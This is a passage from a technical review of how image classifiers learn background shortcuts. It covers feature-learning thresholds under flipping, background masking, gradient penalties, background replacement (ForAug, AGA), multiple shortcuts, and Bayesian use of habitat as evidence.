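The network takes the dot product of each patch with each of several weight vectors. If the result z is small, the network replaces it with z^q/q, where q is at least 3. It then adds these values over all patches. The order of the patches doesn't affect the sum, so moving a feature to another patch has no effect. Any benefit from augmentation in this model must therefore come from something other than the geometric effects described above.

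**Learning a feature.** Let g measure how closely one list of weights matches v_k. At the start, g is about as large as the random initial weights, which have a small typical size σ₀. The network recognises the feature once g is close to 1. Each training step averages over all n pictures, and only a fraction ρ_k of them contain v_k, so

dg/dt ≈ ½ ρ_k g^(q−1)

Because the rate depends on g itself, growth is slow at first and then accelerates. Ignoring constant factors, solving the equation gives

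time to learn v_k ≈ 1/(ρ_k σ₀^(q−2))

**Memorising a picture.** Let h measure how closely the weights match the noise in one picture, with the sign that gives the right label. This noise appears in only one of n pictures, so its share of the average is 1/n. But the noise is longer than the feature, which makes h start at about σ₀σ and multiplies its growth by σ²:

dh/dt ≈ (σ²/2n) h^(q−1)

time to memorise the picture ≈ n/(σ^q σ₀^(q−2))

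The network learns the feature before it memorises the pictures if the first time is shorter. The initial weights cancel out, which leaves

ρ_k > σ^q/n

Once the network labels a training picture correctly with some confidence, that picture contributes little to further training. If ρ_k is far below the threshold, the network uses noise to fit the pictures that contain v_k, and those pictures then do little to help it learn the feature. Multiplying both sides of the rule by n shows that a feature has to appear in more than about σ^q pictures for the network to learn it.

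Shen and colleagues prove a version of this result for one common feature and several rare ones. When the network first fits all the training pictures, it has learned none of the rare features. Its error rate on new pictures that contain them is close to one half, little better than guessing.

### What flipping does in the model

In the model, augmentation turns each good feature into every other one. The training set grows from n to nK pictures, and each feature appears in a fraction 1/K of them. The threshold falls to σ^q/(nK). Every feature is then above the threshold if

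1/K > σ^q/(nK), or σ^q < n

Shen and colleagues prove that when σ^q is much smaller than n, the network learns all K features before it memorises the noise. This condition no longer depends on how rare a feature was originally.

Suppose there are 300 pictures of two dog breeds, 5% of the dogs face left, and σ^q = 30. With q = 3, the noise would be only about three times as long as a feature. The 5% share of left-facing dogs is below the threshold of 30/300, or 10%. Adding a flipped copy of every picture gives 600 pictures, half of them with left-facing dogs, and lowers the threshold to 30/600, or 5%. The share of left-facing dogs therefore rises from half the threshold to ten times it. Without flipping, it would take 6,000 pictures with the original 5% share to reach the same ratio, because both sets contain 300 left-facing dogs.

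These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates. The derivation drops constant factors, and the theorems apply only to features far above or below the threshold. A real network might well learn a view with a share of 5% when the formula gives a threshold of 10%.

The effect also depends on the network being non-linear. Shen and colleagues compare it with a linear classifier that averages the training pictures, for which the threshold is about σ²/√(nd), or about 0.2% with n = 300, σ = 3.1 and d = 90,000. This classifier would learn the left-facing view without any flipping. The non-linear network raises values to the power q, which gives long noise vectors a much greater advantage.

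### From random noise to backgrounds

The noise in the theorems is different in every picture, whereas a background shortcut needs something that many pictures share. Shen and colleagues extend the argument informally to a spurious feature u, such as a lawn, that appears in both classes but more often in one. Pictures of one class increase the weight on u and pictures of the other reduce it, so the rate at which the network learns u depends on the difference in frequency:

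rate of learning u ∝ frequency in class +1 − frequency in class −1

The published derivation appears to contain a mistake. The rate is an average, so it has a factor of 1/n in front of a sum over the pictures that contain u. The number of terms in that sum grows in proportion to n, so the factors of n should cancel. But the last line of the equation keeps the 1/n, which makes the estimated learning time n times too long.

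With the extra factor, the network would always memorise the pictures before it learned the lawn, even if the lawn appeared only with one class. That contradicts their own conclusion that the model can fit its training pictures through u. Their next paragraph also gives the size of the term without the 1/n. The corrected time is

time to learn u ≈ 1/(difference in frequency × σ₀^(q−2))

Suppose the 300 dog pictures include 150 of each breed, with a lawn in 90 pictures of one breed and 30 of the other. The difference is 60 pictures, or 20% of the total. A lawn looks much the same after a left-right flip, so this percentage does not change. The table gives the approximate times in units of 1/σ₀^(q−2).

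| What the network learns | Original pictures | With flipped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Right-facing view | 1 | 2 |
| Left-facing view | 20 | 2 |
| Lawn | 5 | 5 |
| Noise of a single picture | 10 | 20 |

With the original pictures, the network learns the lawn long before it learns the left-facing view, so it can use the lawn to label many of the left-facing dogs. With flipped copies, it learns both views before the lawn. Flipping could therefore reduce background reliance even though every lawn is still in the pictures.

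This benefit is limited. The model still learns the lawn faster than the noise, so it can use the lawn to help fit any picture that the two views don't account for. If the lawn appeared behind 95% of one breed and 5% of the other, the net difference would be 45% of all pictures. The model would need about 2.2 units of time to learn the lawn, only slightly more than for the two views. With four equally common views instead of two, each view would take 4 units, so the model would learn the lawn first.

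The left-facing dogs are also a convenient example because a flip creates the missing view. No rotation, shift or flip turns a side view into a front view, or a puppy into an adult. When these features are the rare ones, geometric augmentation cannot equalise their frequencies as it does in the model. Tests on natural scenes are also less encouraging. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2023) reports that the accuracy of CIFAR classifiers still differed between background colours after augmentation.

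### Moving only the spurious feature

Shen and colleagues tested their argument on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. They generated one row of random values and added it to the first color channel of training pictures, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The row was the same for both classes, so only its vertical position indicated the label. They varied the proportion of training pictures that contained the row and tested on pictures without it, as in the standard test.

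They compared three ways of preparing the training pictures:

- A fixed crop of the central 28 × 28 pixels, with no augmentation.
- A random 28 × 28 crop in every epoch, which moves the animal and the row together.
- The fixed central crop, but with the row moved up or down by at most 2 pixels at random in every epoch. All other pixels stay as they were.

The last version separates augmentation's effect on the spurious feature from any other benefit it has. The row is at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, counting from 0 at the top, so moving it by up to 2 pixels never makes the two ranges overlap. A network could still identify every marked training picture from the height of the row, yet moving the row improved accuracy on unmarked test pictures. Accuracy also improved with heights of 12 and 19, where the ranges are closer together but still separate.

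This supports the idea that a signal can become harder to learn without becoming less reliable. If a network treats the row at each of the five possible heights as a separate feature, each feature appears only a fifth as often. In the model, learning any one of them would take five times as long, which leaves more time to learn what cats and dogs look like.

With heights of 15 and 16, the two ranges share four of their five possible positions. Accuracy with augmentation then stayed about the same however many training pictures contained the row. The row had become an unreliable signal, so this result is weaker evidence about learning speed. Random crops could give higher accuracy than moving the row alone. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the crops also shifting useful features of the animals. They report the accuracies, averaged over five training runs, only in graphs.

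The signal in the experiment depends entirely on position. A network that ignored position could not have used the row, so any reliance on it requires something like the border effect that Kayhan and van Gemert found. A number whose shape identifies a breed is different, because moving it by 2 pixels leaves the shape intact. A network can also still recognise a lawn or a stretch of water after such a shift, by its colour and texture.

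### What an augmented picture is worth

Shen and colleagues also estimated how much an augmented copy contributes compared with a new photograph. They used all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and kept the training set at 50,000 pictures, some of them originals and the rest randomly altered copies of those originals. With 60% originals, for example, the set had 30,000 originals and one copy each of 20,000 of them. With 20%, it had 10,000 originals and four copies of each. The copies stayed the same throughout training.

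When at least half of the training set was original pictures, adding altered copies raised test accuracy almost as much as adding new pictures. For example, 25,000 pictures with one altered copy each gave nearly the same accuracy as 50,000 different pictures. One copy per picture is probably too few to teach a network that position never matters. Shen and colleagues take the result as support for their view that augmentation works by making useful features easier to learn.

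The result may not carry over to small fine-grained datasets. Even with half the originals removed, CIFAR-10 has about 2,500 different pictures per class, far more than Stanford Dogs or CUB. Its classes are also much easier to tell apart.

More importantly for background reliance, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not measure whether augmented copies break an association between background and class. In the earlier fence example, the chance difference between two breeds with 30 pictures each had a standard deviation of 0.118. Adding 30 new photographs per breed would reduce this to √(0.42/60), or 0.084, but adding 30 flipped copies per breed would leave it at 0.118, because each copy repeats the background of its original.

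Adding more pictures of a common view can even lower accuracy. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues used artificial pictures made of a row of 15 pixels, with the useful feature in one pixel and noise in the rest. They trained a small convolutional network on a balanced set, in which the feature appeared equally often at each position, and then on the same set with extra pictures that all had the feature at position 3. Unless the noise was very strong, the larger set gave the same or lower accuracy on a balanced test. The extra pictures helped little at the other positions, although a convolutional network is supposed to apply what it learns at one position to the others.

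### Assumptions behind the theorems

The proofs cover a two-layer network with an unusual activation function and very few filters. They assume that every training step uses all the images, whereas real training uses small random batches. The theorem about rare features describes the network when it first fits the whole training set. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the network might learn those features if training continued, although they expect the remaining errors to be too small to have much effect.

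The assumptions about the data are also strict. The good features must be at right angles to one another, and each picture contains only one of them in full. The main proofs assume that the noise in different pictures is independent, which excludes shared backgrounds such as lawns. Shen and colleagues say their proof can be extended to a spurious feature that appears in enough pictures, but give only an informal argument.

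The number of values in each patch, d, must also be much larger than n², where n is the number of training pictures. For 300 pictures, that means far more than 90,000 values per patch, while a whole colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. It is conjectured that d much larger than n would be enough, but this has not been proved. Stanford Dogs has 12,000 training pictures, so even this weaker condition would require far more than 12,000 values per patch, and 12,000 is already about a twelfth of the values in a whole picture.

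## The view that the background must be removed, penalised or replaced

Rotating, shifting or flipping a whole photograph keeps the dog and its background together. If lawns appear in 90% of beagle pictures and 40% of basset hound pictures, those percentages stay the same after a developer adds nine altered copies of every picture. The copies may delay a network in learning to use the lawn, as Shen and colleagues argue, but the lawn predicts the breed as well as before.

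People who hold this view want training to treat the background separately from the object. A developer can blank out the background, penalise the classifier for using it, or replace it with another. All three methods need a mask, which marks each pixel as object or background.

### Blanking pixels or features

Early masking blanks the background pixels before the picture enters the network. Late masking feeds in the whole picture and blanks the internal features at background positions. Let x be the picture and m its mask, with 1 for object pixels and 0 for the rest. The main part of the network, h, turns the picture into a grid of features, and the final part, g, averages the grid and computes the class scores y:

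early masking: y = g(h(x ⊙ m))

late masking: y = g(h(x) ⊙ m′)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position, and m′ is the mask shrunk to the size of the feature grid.

Aniraj and colleagues tested both on CUB. They made their masks with a segmentation network, which outlines objects, trained on the human-drawn bird outlines that come with the dataset. They compared a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) with a vision transformer (ViT-B), which cuts a picture into patches and, in every layer, updates each patch's values using those of all the others. In the table, "frozen" means they trained only the final layer, and "fine-tuned" means they trained the whole network. The figures show percentage accuracy over 200 species on ordinary CUB test pictures and on Waterbirds, where the scenes are new.

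| Network | Training | CUB, frozen | CUB, fine-tuned | Waterbirds, frozen | Waterbirds, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary | 88.0 | 89.6 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Early masking | 85.7 | 90.3 | 80.1 | 87.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late masking | 87.7 | 88.8 | 78.0 | 78.4 |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 89.2 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B | Early masking | 90.1 | 91.4 | 86.9 | 88.8 |
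| ViT-B | Late masking | 88.6 | 90.7 | 76.6 | 74.8 |

Early masking gave the highest accuracy on new scenes for both networks, whether frozen or fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the ordinary transformer barely changed its accuracy on CUB but lowered its accuracy on Waterbirds by more than eight points, a problem that a developer could miss.

The new backgrounds don't cause all of the loss between CUB and Waterbirds. The fine-tuned networks with early masking received no background in either test and still lost 3.3 points (ConvNeXt-B) and 2.6 points (ViT-B), probably because of worse masks and flaws in the pasting. The ordinary fine-tuned networks lost 13.4 and 21.0 points, so the new backgrounds probably account for most of that. Aniraj and colleagues trained every network with RandAugment, a standard routine that applies random transformations such as rotations, shifts and colour changes, so the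 experiment doesn't show how much RandAugment helped.

Late masking works less well because features mix information from different places. ConvNeXt-B reduces a 224-pixel-wide image to a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell covers a 32 × 32 pixel square, but the network computes it from a much larger area, so a cell over a gull's head can contain information about the water below. Masking the features one stage earlier raised the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.4% to 80.0%, still well below the 87.0% from early masking.

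A transformer mixes information across the whole picture in every layer. It also has a class token, an extra set of values that summarises the picture and belongs to no position. The ViT-B in the table used both the class token and the average of the patches. With late masking and fine-tuning, the patch average alone reached 84.5% on Waterbirds, about ten points more than the two combined. Background information in the class token may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the class token alone reached 80.5%, also more than the two combined.

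Masking during training isn't always enough. The frozen ConvNeXt-B trained on masked pictures scored 67.2% on Waterbirds pictures with their backgrounds left in, hardly better than the ordinary network. It reached 80.1% only when the test pictures were masked too. The frozen ViT-B kept more of the benefit without test masks, scoring 82.2%. For the convolutional network at least, users would have to run a segmentation network on every new picture.

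### Mask errors and outlines

Aniraj and colleagues measured their masks with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Their bird masks scored 96.1% on CUB and 91.8% on Waterbirds. If the true bird and the predicted bird each cover 10,000 pixels, a score of 91.8% means the mask leaves out 820 pixels of bird and includes 820 pixels of background. Whether the missing pixels are part of a wing or the whole bill matters a great deal for telling two sparrows apart.

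The masks also depended on hand-drawn outlines of thousands of birds. Stanford Dogs has only bounding boxes, which contain background as well as the dog. Aniraj and colleagues list the need for outlines as a limitation, along with the computing time of a second network.

A perfect mask would still leave the outline of the object. The outline is mostly useful because it shows the object's own shape, but it can also hold traces of the scene. The visible part of a swimming gull ends in a nearly flat line where the water hides its legs, and a network could use that line as a sign of water even with every water pixel blanked. Replacing the background doesn't help, because a gull pasted onto a meadow keeps its flat lower edge. Aniraj and colleagues didn't test this cue. One test would be to fill each bird with a single colour and check how often a network still classifies the species correctly,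 although the result would combine the effects of body shape and traces of the scene.

Synthetic marks are easier to remove. Early masking completely deletes a number in the corner of a picture, whereas shifts and rotations delete it only sometimes. But if a semi-transparent watermark crosses the dog, the part inside the mask would remain.

### Penalising background influence

With a penalty, the background stays in the picture and training discourages the network from using it:

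total loss = classification loss + α × background influence

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is too small, using the lawn adds little to the network's penalty. If it is too large, the network may reduce the penalty by ignoring the whole picture, including the dog. Methods differ in how they measure influence. ISNet, by Bassi and colleagues, for example, uses layer-wise relevance propagation.

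*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) penalises the input gradients of background pixels. A pixel's input gradient is the rate at which a class score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. Suppose a network computes the score for "beagle" as 3a + b, where a is the value of a dog pixel and b that of a grass pixel. The gradients are 3 and 1. The penalty is the sum of the squared background gradients, here 1² = 1. It is multiplied by a coefficient α, so with α = 0.1 it adds 0.1 to the loss. Training will then reduce the weight on the grass pixel unless this raises the classification loss by more than it lowers the weighted penalty.

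Nagano and colleagues get their masks from photographs edited with ALIA, an earlier augmentation method that uses an image generator to change an object's surroundings according to a text description. They compare each edited picture with its original, and treat pixels that changed a lot as background and the rest as object. Nobody has to outline objects by hand, and the network needs no masks once it is trained. However, the masks are rough, and Nagano and colleagues acknowledge that many include leftover background or flaws from the generator.

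They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on three datasets, including iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of wild animals. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | CUB | iWildCam | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 70.8 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| With ALIA pictures | 71.7 | 83.5 | 71.4 |
| With ALIA pictures and the penalty | 72.0 | 84.4 | 80.7 |

The penalty added 9.3 points on Waterbirds but only 0.3 on CUB. Waterbirds has just two classes and a strong planted association between class and background, so ignoring the background can help a lot. The CUB test pictures have the same kinds of backgrounds as the training pictures, so relying on them does little harm. Without a test on new backgrounds, we can't tell from the small gain on CUB whether the network relied less on natural backgrounds.

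Rough masks did little harm. When Nagano and colleagues enlarged or shrank the object region by 30% of its area, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on either CUB or Waterbirds. A control experiment on drawing boxes around CUB birds suggests that it matters where the penalty is applied. A network trained without a penalty scored 62.3%. Penalising the gradients of every pixel lowered this to 61.1%, but penalising only those from the wrong part of the picture raised it to 65.1%.

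But a small gradient doesn't guarantee that the background has no influence, because it measures only the effect of slight changes. For example, a grass detector might output 1 if a patch is more than 50% green and 0 otherwise. On a lawn that is 80% green, a slight change in colour has no effect, so the gradient is zero, but replacing the lawn with a sofa changes the output from 1 to 0. The penalty for edited pictures also covers only the correct class's score, so it misses background that affects another class's score, as a heatmap for a single class does.

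### Cutting out, filling in and recombining

Replacing the background changes the training data instead of the loss. If a dog appears on many different backgrounds unrelated to its breed, the backgrounds don't help a network identify the breed. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach.

The segmentation step uses a program that outlines objects described in a text prompt. The prompt gives the class name and a broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse", and the program produces up to three candidate masks per picture.

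**Fill in.** For each candidate, an inpainting network removes the object and fills the hole with plausible scenery. Six classifiers then help to choose the best mask. The cut-out should look like its class and the filled background should not:

score = ln(class probability for the cut-out) + ln(1 − class probability for the background) + size term

If a mask contains the whole horse, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.05, which gives a score of −0.22 − 0.05 = −0.27 before the size term. If a mask misses the head, they might be 0.5 and 0.4, which gives −0.69 − 0.51 = −1.20. The program chooses the first mask because its score is higher. The size term discourages very large cut-outs.

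In the recombine step, the program places each object on a random background at a random position in every epoch, and varies the object's size. It then blurs the edges slightly and then applies the usual augmentations.

The scoring rule has a weakness when the classifiers rely on the background. If they associate water with gulls, including some water in a gull's mask raises the first term, and leaving less water in the background raises the second. The rule could then favour masks that include water as well as the bird. On ImageNet validation pictures, an average of 91.0% of each mask's area lay inside the human-drawn box around the object, but these boxes can also contain background such as water.

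Random backgrounds remove the association between scene and class. Suppose again that the sea appears behind 70% of seabirds and 10% of landbirds, with equal numbers of both. If every bird gets a random background from the whole collection, about 40% of each group will have the sea behind them. But Nauen and colleagues also mix in original pictures. If half the pictures are originals, the shares are 55% and 25%, so half of the difference remains. Their best schedule increases the proportion of originals as training goes on. Without originals, a small vision transformer (ViT-S) reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet, below the 79.1% from ordinary training. With them, it reached 81.2%.

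Inpainting fills only the hole left by the object, so marks in the corner of an image stay in the background. But once backgrounds are swapped between breeds, a number that used to identify beagles appears behind every breed, so it no longer identifies them.

### What ForAug improves

Nauen and colleagues tested ForAug on fine-grained datasets mainly by using it in pretraining. They trained networks on ImageNet with and without it, then fine-tuned them on aircraft models, cars, flowers, food and pet breeds. On aircraft, pretraining with ForAug raised accuracy from 71.7% to 79.0% for ViT-B and from 72.4% to 78.6% for ViT-S. On food, ViT-B gained 1.1 points and ViT-S gained 0.5. Convolutional ResNets improved on average, but not on every dataset.

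Fine-tuning didn't use ForAug, so the training pictures still contained any association between aircraft models and their surroundings. These gains therefore show that ImageNet training with ForAug produced more useful features, not that replacing backgrounds removed a shortcut from a small fine-grained dataset. Training a ResNet-50 from scratch on iNaturalist species photographs was a more direct test, and ForAug raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 63.6%. But the test pictures were ordinary photographs, so this gain doesn't measure background reliance either.

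ForAug also changes the size and position of objects, which could explain some of the gains. Nauen and colleagues studied the backgrounds separately by varying their source. They used TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. The table gives accuracy in percent for two small transformers.

| Source of the background | ViT-Ti | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| The object's own picture, filled in | 67.2 | 69.9 |
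| Any picture of the same class | 70.0 | 75.5 |
| Any picture in the dataset | 70.1 | 77.5 |

Exchanging backgrounds within a class stops a network from memorising a picture by a detail such as the red cushion beside one pug, but keeps the link between scene and class. It still accounts for most of the improvement, 2.8 of 2.9 points for ViT-Ti and 5.6 of 7.6 for ViT-S. On ordinary test pictures, preventing this memorisation therefore seems to matter more than breaking the link, which is unsurprising because the link still holds in those pictures and can even help.

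Nauen and colleagues measured background reliance by comparing accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds in three datasets: their own recombined ImageNet pictures, ImageNet-9, and CounterAnimal, which contains animals in common and uncommon surroundings. They report that ForAug narrowed the gap for all the transformers, mainly by raising accuracy on the unusual backgrounds. They give the individual values only in a graph.

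On ImageNet-9, Nauen and colleagues compare random backgrounds with the original pictures instead of Mixed-Same. Their gap therefore includes the effect of pasting, which training on pasted objects may reduce. CounterAnimal uses ordinary photographs, so its result is better evidence that the networks rely less on natural scenes.

They also calculated a "foreground focus" from heatmaps, by dividing the object's share of the total importance by its share of the area. An object that covers 40% of the picture and receives 60% of the importance has a focus of 1.5. ForAug raised this value for most networks.

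With ForAug, accuracy on TinyImageNet was stable when Nauen and colleagues enlarged the object masks, leaving a rim of the old background, but dropped quickly when they shrank the masks and cut off parts of the object. For breeds that differ mainly in the face, a mask that is too large is probably safer than one that is too small.

### Backgrounds from an image generator

ForAug can only use scenes that are already in the dataset, so if a collection of dog photographs contains no snow, the recombined pictures won't either. *Data Augmentation for Image Classification using Generative AI* (Rahat, Hossain and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, AGA, that generates new scenes instead. AGA cuts out the object, then builds a request from one of 3 instructions, one of 18 places and one of 13 times of day or seasons, which gives 702 possible requests. A language model turns the request into a description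 of a scene without naming the animal, and an image generator draws the scene. AGA then pastes the original object onto it, sometimes flipped, rotated or rescaled. The object's pixels come from the real photograph, which matters for fine-grained classes. In one of the paper's examples, generators that redrew the whole picture lost the red ring around a bird's neck.

Rahat and colleagues trained on 4,994 CUB pictures, 6,052 from iWildCam and 13,046 from ten ImageNet classes, a set they call ImageNet10. On ImageNet10, AGA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained from scratch from 86.8% to 94.6%. The CUB results are less certain, because Nagano and colleagues ran several of the same comparisons with the same kind of pretrained network and got different results. CutMix, which appears in the table, pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes their labels.

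| Training on CUB | Accuracy in Rahat and colleagues | Accuracy in Nagano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 64.9% | 70.8% |
| RandAugment | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| CutMix | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ALIA | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| AGA, two generated pictures per original | 73.2% | not tested |

ALIA improves on training with the original images by 7.3 points in one column and 0.9 in the other, and these gains differ almost entirely because the baselines do. AGA's gain of 8.3 points is measured against the weaker baseline, so its one-point lead over ALIA is a safer guide to what it adds.

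Training time may also explain part of the gain on ImageNet10. Rahat and colleagues list 100 epochs for every network, and adding two generated pictures per original triples the number of steps in an epoch. Nauen and colleagues repeated the comparison with an equal number of steps. A ResNet-50 scored 90.2% with CutMix, 89.8% with AGA and 91.7% with ForAug. For the smallest transformer, AGA still beat CutMix by 1.7 points. Nauen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, ForAug, and could not repeat the original training exactly because Rahat and colleagues had not published their training code.

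Neither set of results for AGA includes a test with exchanged backgrounds. Rahat and colleagues tested their ImageNet10 networks on sketches and on newly collected photographs. The largest gain on the new photographs was 23.5 points, but that test has only 102 pictures, so the gain amounts to 24 pictures. Sketches differ from photographs in colour and texture as well as background, so better accuracy on them could have several causes.

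*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares generated and exact background replacement more directly. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. Exact background swaps, made with the known outline of each bird, raised this to 94.0%. Edits made by an image generator and checked by another model raised it only to 80.0%. The generator almost never damaged the object, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background to the other type.

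Damage to the object would be worse. Alavi simulated this on a version of Waterbirds by pasting in a bird of the other class while keeping the old label. When 5% of the edited pictures had this fault, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. That version also had a watermark that the edits didn't change, and the network could use it to fit the wrongly labelled birds. Accuracy fell less when the watermark was randomised too.

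### When one shortcut replaces another

The watermark is one example behind a more general objection. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) argue that pictures usually contain several shortcuts and that suppressing one can make a network rely more on the others. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the type of car is correlated with both the kind of background and a second object. It has 8,000 training pictures, according to the paper's supplement. They also found that watermarks affect nearly every modern image classifier they tested, including large ones. Methods designed to remove shortcuts still worked poorly when there was more than one.

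Alavi uses a simple model that adds up evidence to explain how this can happen. Each feature has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often it agrees with the label in training. In the example, a background that agrees 95% of the time has a weight of 2.9, a watermark that agrees 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and the bird itself has a weight of 2.0. The classifier adds the weights of the features that point to the right class, subtracts the others, and is correct if the total is positive. Training with random backgrounds sets the background's weight to zero.

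| Test pictures | Total before | Total with random backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the background misleads | 2.0 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.3 | 2.0 + 2.2 = 4.2 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.7 | 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 |
| Both mislead | 2.0 − 2.9 − 2.2 = −3.1 | 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2 |

The classifier now gets images wrong when only the watermark is misleading. It got these right before, but the background no longer offsets the watermark, whose weight hasn't changed. The lowest total, however, has risen from −3.1 to −0.2. In this model, removing a shortcut can make results worse for some groups, but it can never lower worst-group accuracy.

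Real networks behaved similarly on Waterbirds pictures with an added watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The harm was larger when the object provided weaker evidence. On small pictures of cats and dogs with eight added marks, randomising four of the marks lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Alavi discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

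Li and colleagues propose Last Layer Ensemble as a remedy, which puts several final layers on one shared network, trains each against a different shortcut, and combines their outputs. The developer must know the shortcuts in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes the same limit in the usual tests, which can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut but not that it uses relevant features.

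A developer may not need to find every shortcut, though. In Alavi's model, all groups are classified correctly once the object's weight exceeds the combined weight of the remaining shortcuts. If the bird has a weight of 2.0, this holds when a leftover watermark has a weight of 1.5, but not when it has a weight of 2.2. The condition is harder to meet for similar-looking breeds, because the evidence from the animal is weaker and even a modest leftover association can outweigh it.

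## The view that the background is useful evidence

The background can be evidence of an image's class, but masking, penalties and background replacement are all meant to stop a classifier from using it. If one of two similar sparrows lives in salt marshes and the other in dry grassland, a marsh behind the bird is a good reason to favour the marsh species. A classifier that ignores the background will make more mistakes wherever the two species keep to their usual habitats.

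In *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) therefore object to calling such pairings spurious. In *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024) give the example of a small yellowish object that few people would take for an apple on a tennis court, though they might in a supermarket.

### What the habitat adds

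Suppose two species are equally common, and a marsh appears in 80% of pictures of species A and 20% of pictures of species B. The marsh is four times as likely with A, so its likelihood ratio is 4:1. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the odds from the bird itself:

odds of A = odds from the bird × likelihood ratio of the scene

If the bird's appearance favours neither A nor B, a background that favours A by 4:1 raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%. If the markings favour B by 9:1, the same background brings the odds of A to 4:9, a probability of 31%, and the classifier still chooses B.

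Suppose the same classifier is used in a region where the marsh appears in 20% of A's pictures and 80% of B's. When a bird in a marsh looks equally like A and B, the correct probability of A is 20%, but the classifier still outputs 80%.

The risk a developer takes by using the scene depends on how informative the bird itself is. The table compares birds whose markings give no evidence of species with birds whose markings favour one species by 3:1 and indicate the correct one 75% of the time. It assumes that the absence of a marsh favours B by 4:1 in training.

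| Evidence used | Habitat as in training | Habitat uninformative | Habitat reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided bird alone | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Undecided bird and scene | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Bird with 3:1 markings alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Bird with 3:1 markings and scene | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The scene always outweighs markings that favour one species by 3:1, so the classifier follows the scene whenever the two disagree. Compared with using the markings alone, this raises accuracy by 5 percentage points in the usual habitat and lowers it by 55 when the link between species and habitat is reversed. For birds whose markings favour neither species, using the scene can raise or lower accuracy by 30 points. The background is therefore most useful when the object is distant, partly hidden or ambiguous.

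Multiplying the odds is correct only if, within each species, the bird's appearance doesn't depend on the scene. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, prove the general rule for two classes under this condition:

log-odds from both = log-odds from foreground + log-odds from background − log-odds of the class before seeing either

Both predictions include how common the class is, so the last term keeps that from being counted twice. Swimming birds break the condition because water hides their legs. A classifier that treats the missing legs and the water as separate evidence counts some of the same evidence twice.

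### How much networks gain from context

For *Object Recognition with and without Objects* (2016), Zhu, Xie and Yuille trained one network on ImageNet objects cropped to their bounding boxes and another on images with those boxes blacked out. The background network classified 14.4% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Adding its scores to those of the object network raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.8%. The background therefore carried a lot of information about the class, but most of it was redundant when the object was visible.

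Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, report a larger effect. When they moved ImageNet objects onto black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points, though the unfamiliar backgrounds may have caused some of this loss. They also pasted objects onto real scenes that were progressively less related to them. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related scenes than on the most related ones, and all 35 networks they tested showed the decline. Every picture in this comparison was a composite, so pasting explains less of the difference, but the result doesn't show whether related scenes raised accuracy or unrelated scenes lowered it.

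Their background-only test suggests that backgrounds are less useful as evidence in fine-grained datasets. Six representative networks classified the missing object correctly in 13.3% of pictures on average. When they were wrong, about a quarter of their predictions were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one. A background that shows only that the object is some kind of dog helps to narrow down ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it doesn't help when all the classes are dogs.

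### Separate models for animal and place

Picek and colleagues wanted to identify individual lynxes, which often look alike but tend to stay in particular areas. Their dataset has 6,743 camera-trap pictures of 103 animals from 81 locations. They trained on pictures from before 2020 and tested on later ones.

A network given only the background did nearly as well as the others at known locations but failed completely at new ones. Masking the background slightly lowered overall accuracy but raised it at new locations. Picek and colleagues therefore trained a network on the animal alone and multiplied its output by a separate prior, which assigns each lynx a lower probability the farther the camera is from that animal's usual location. The camera's location can come from GPS data or from a second network that recognises the place from the background.

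Multiplication works only if the probabilities are realistic. A classifier that is right 80% of the time but reports 99% confidence gives its evidence odds of 99:1 instead of 4:1. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Picek and colleagues let the network choose T for each picture, and train it towards higher values for animals with few pictures:

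target T = 1 − ln(pictures of this animal / pictures of the most photographed animal)

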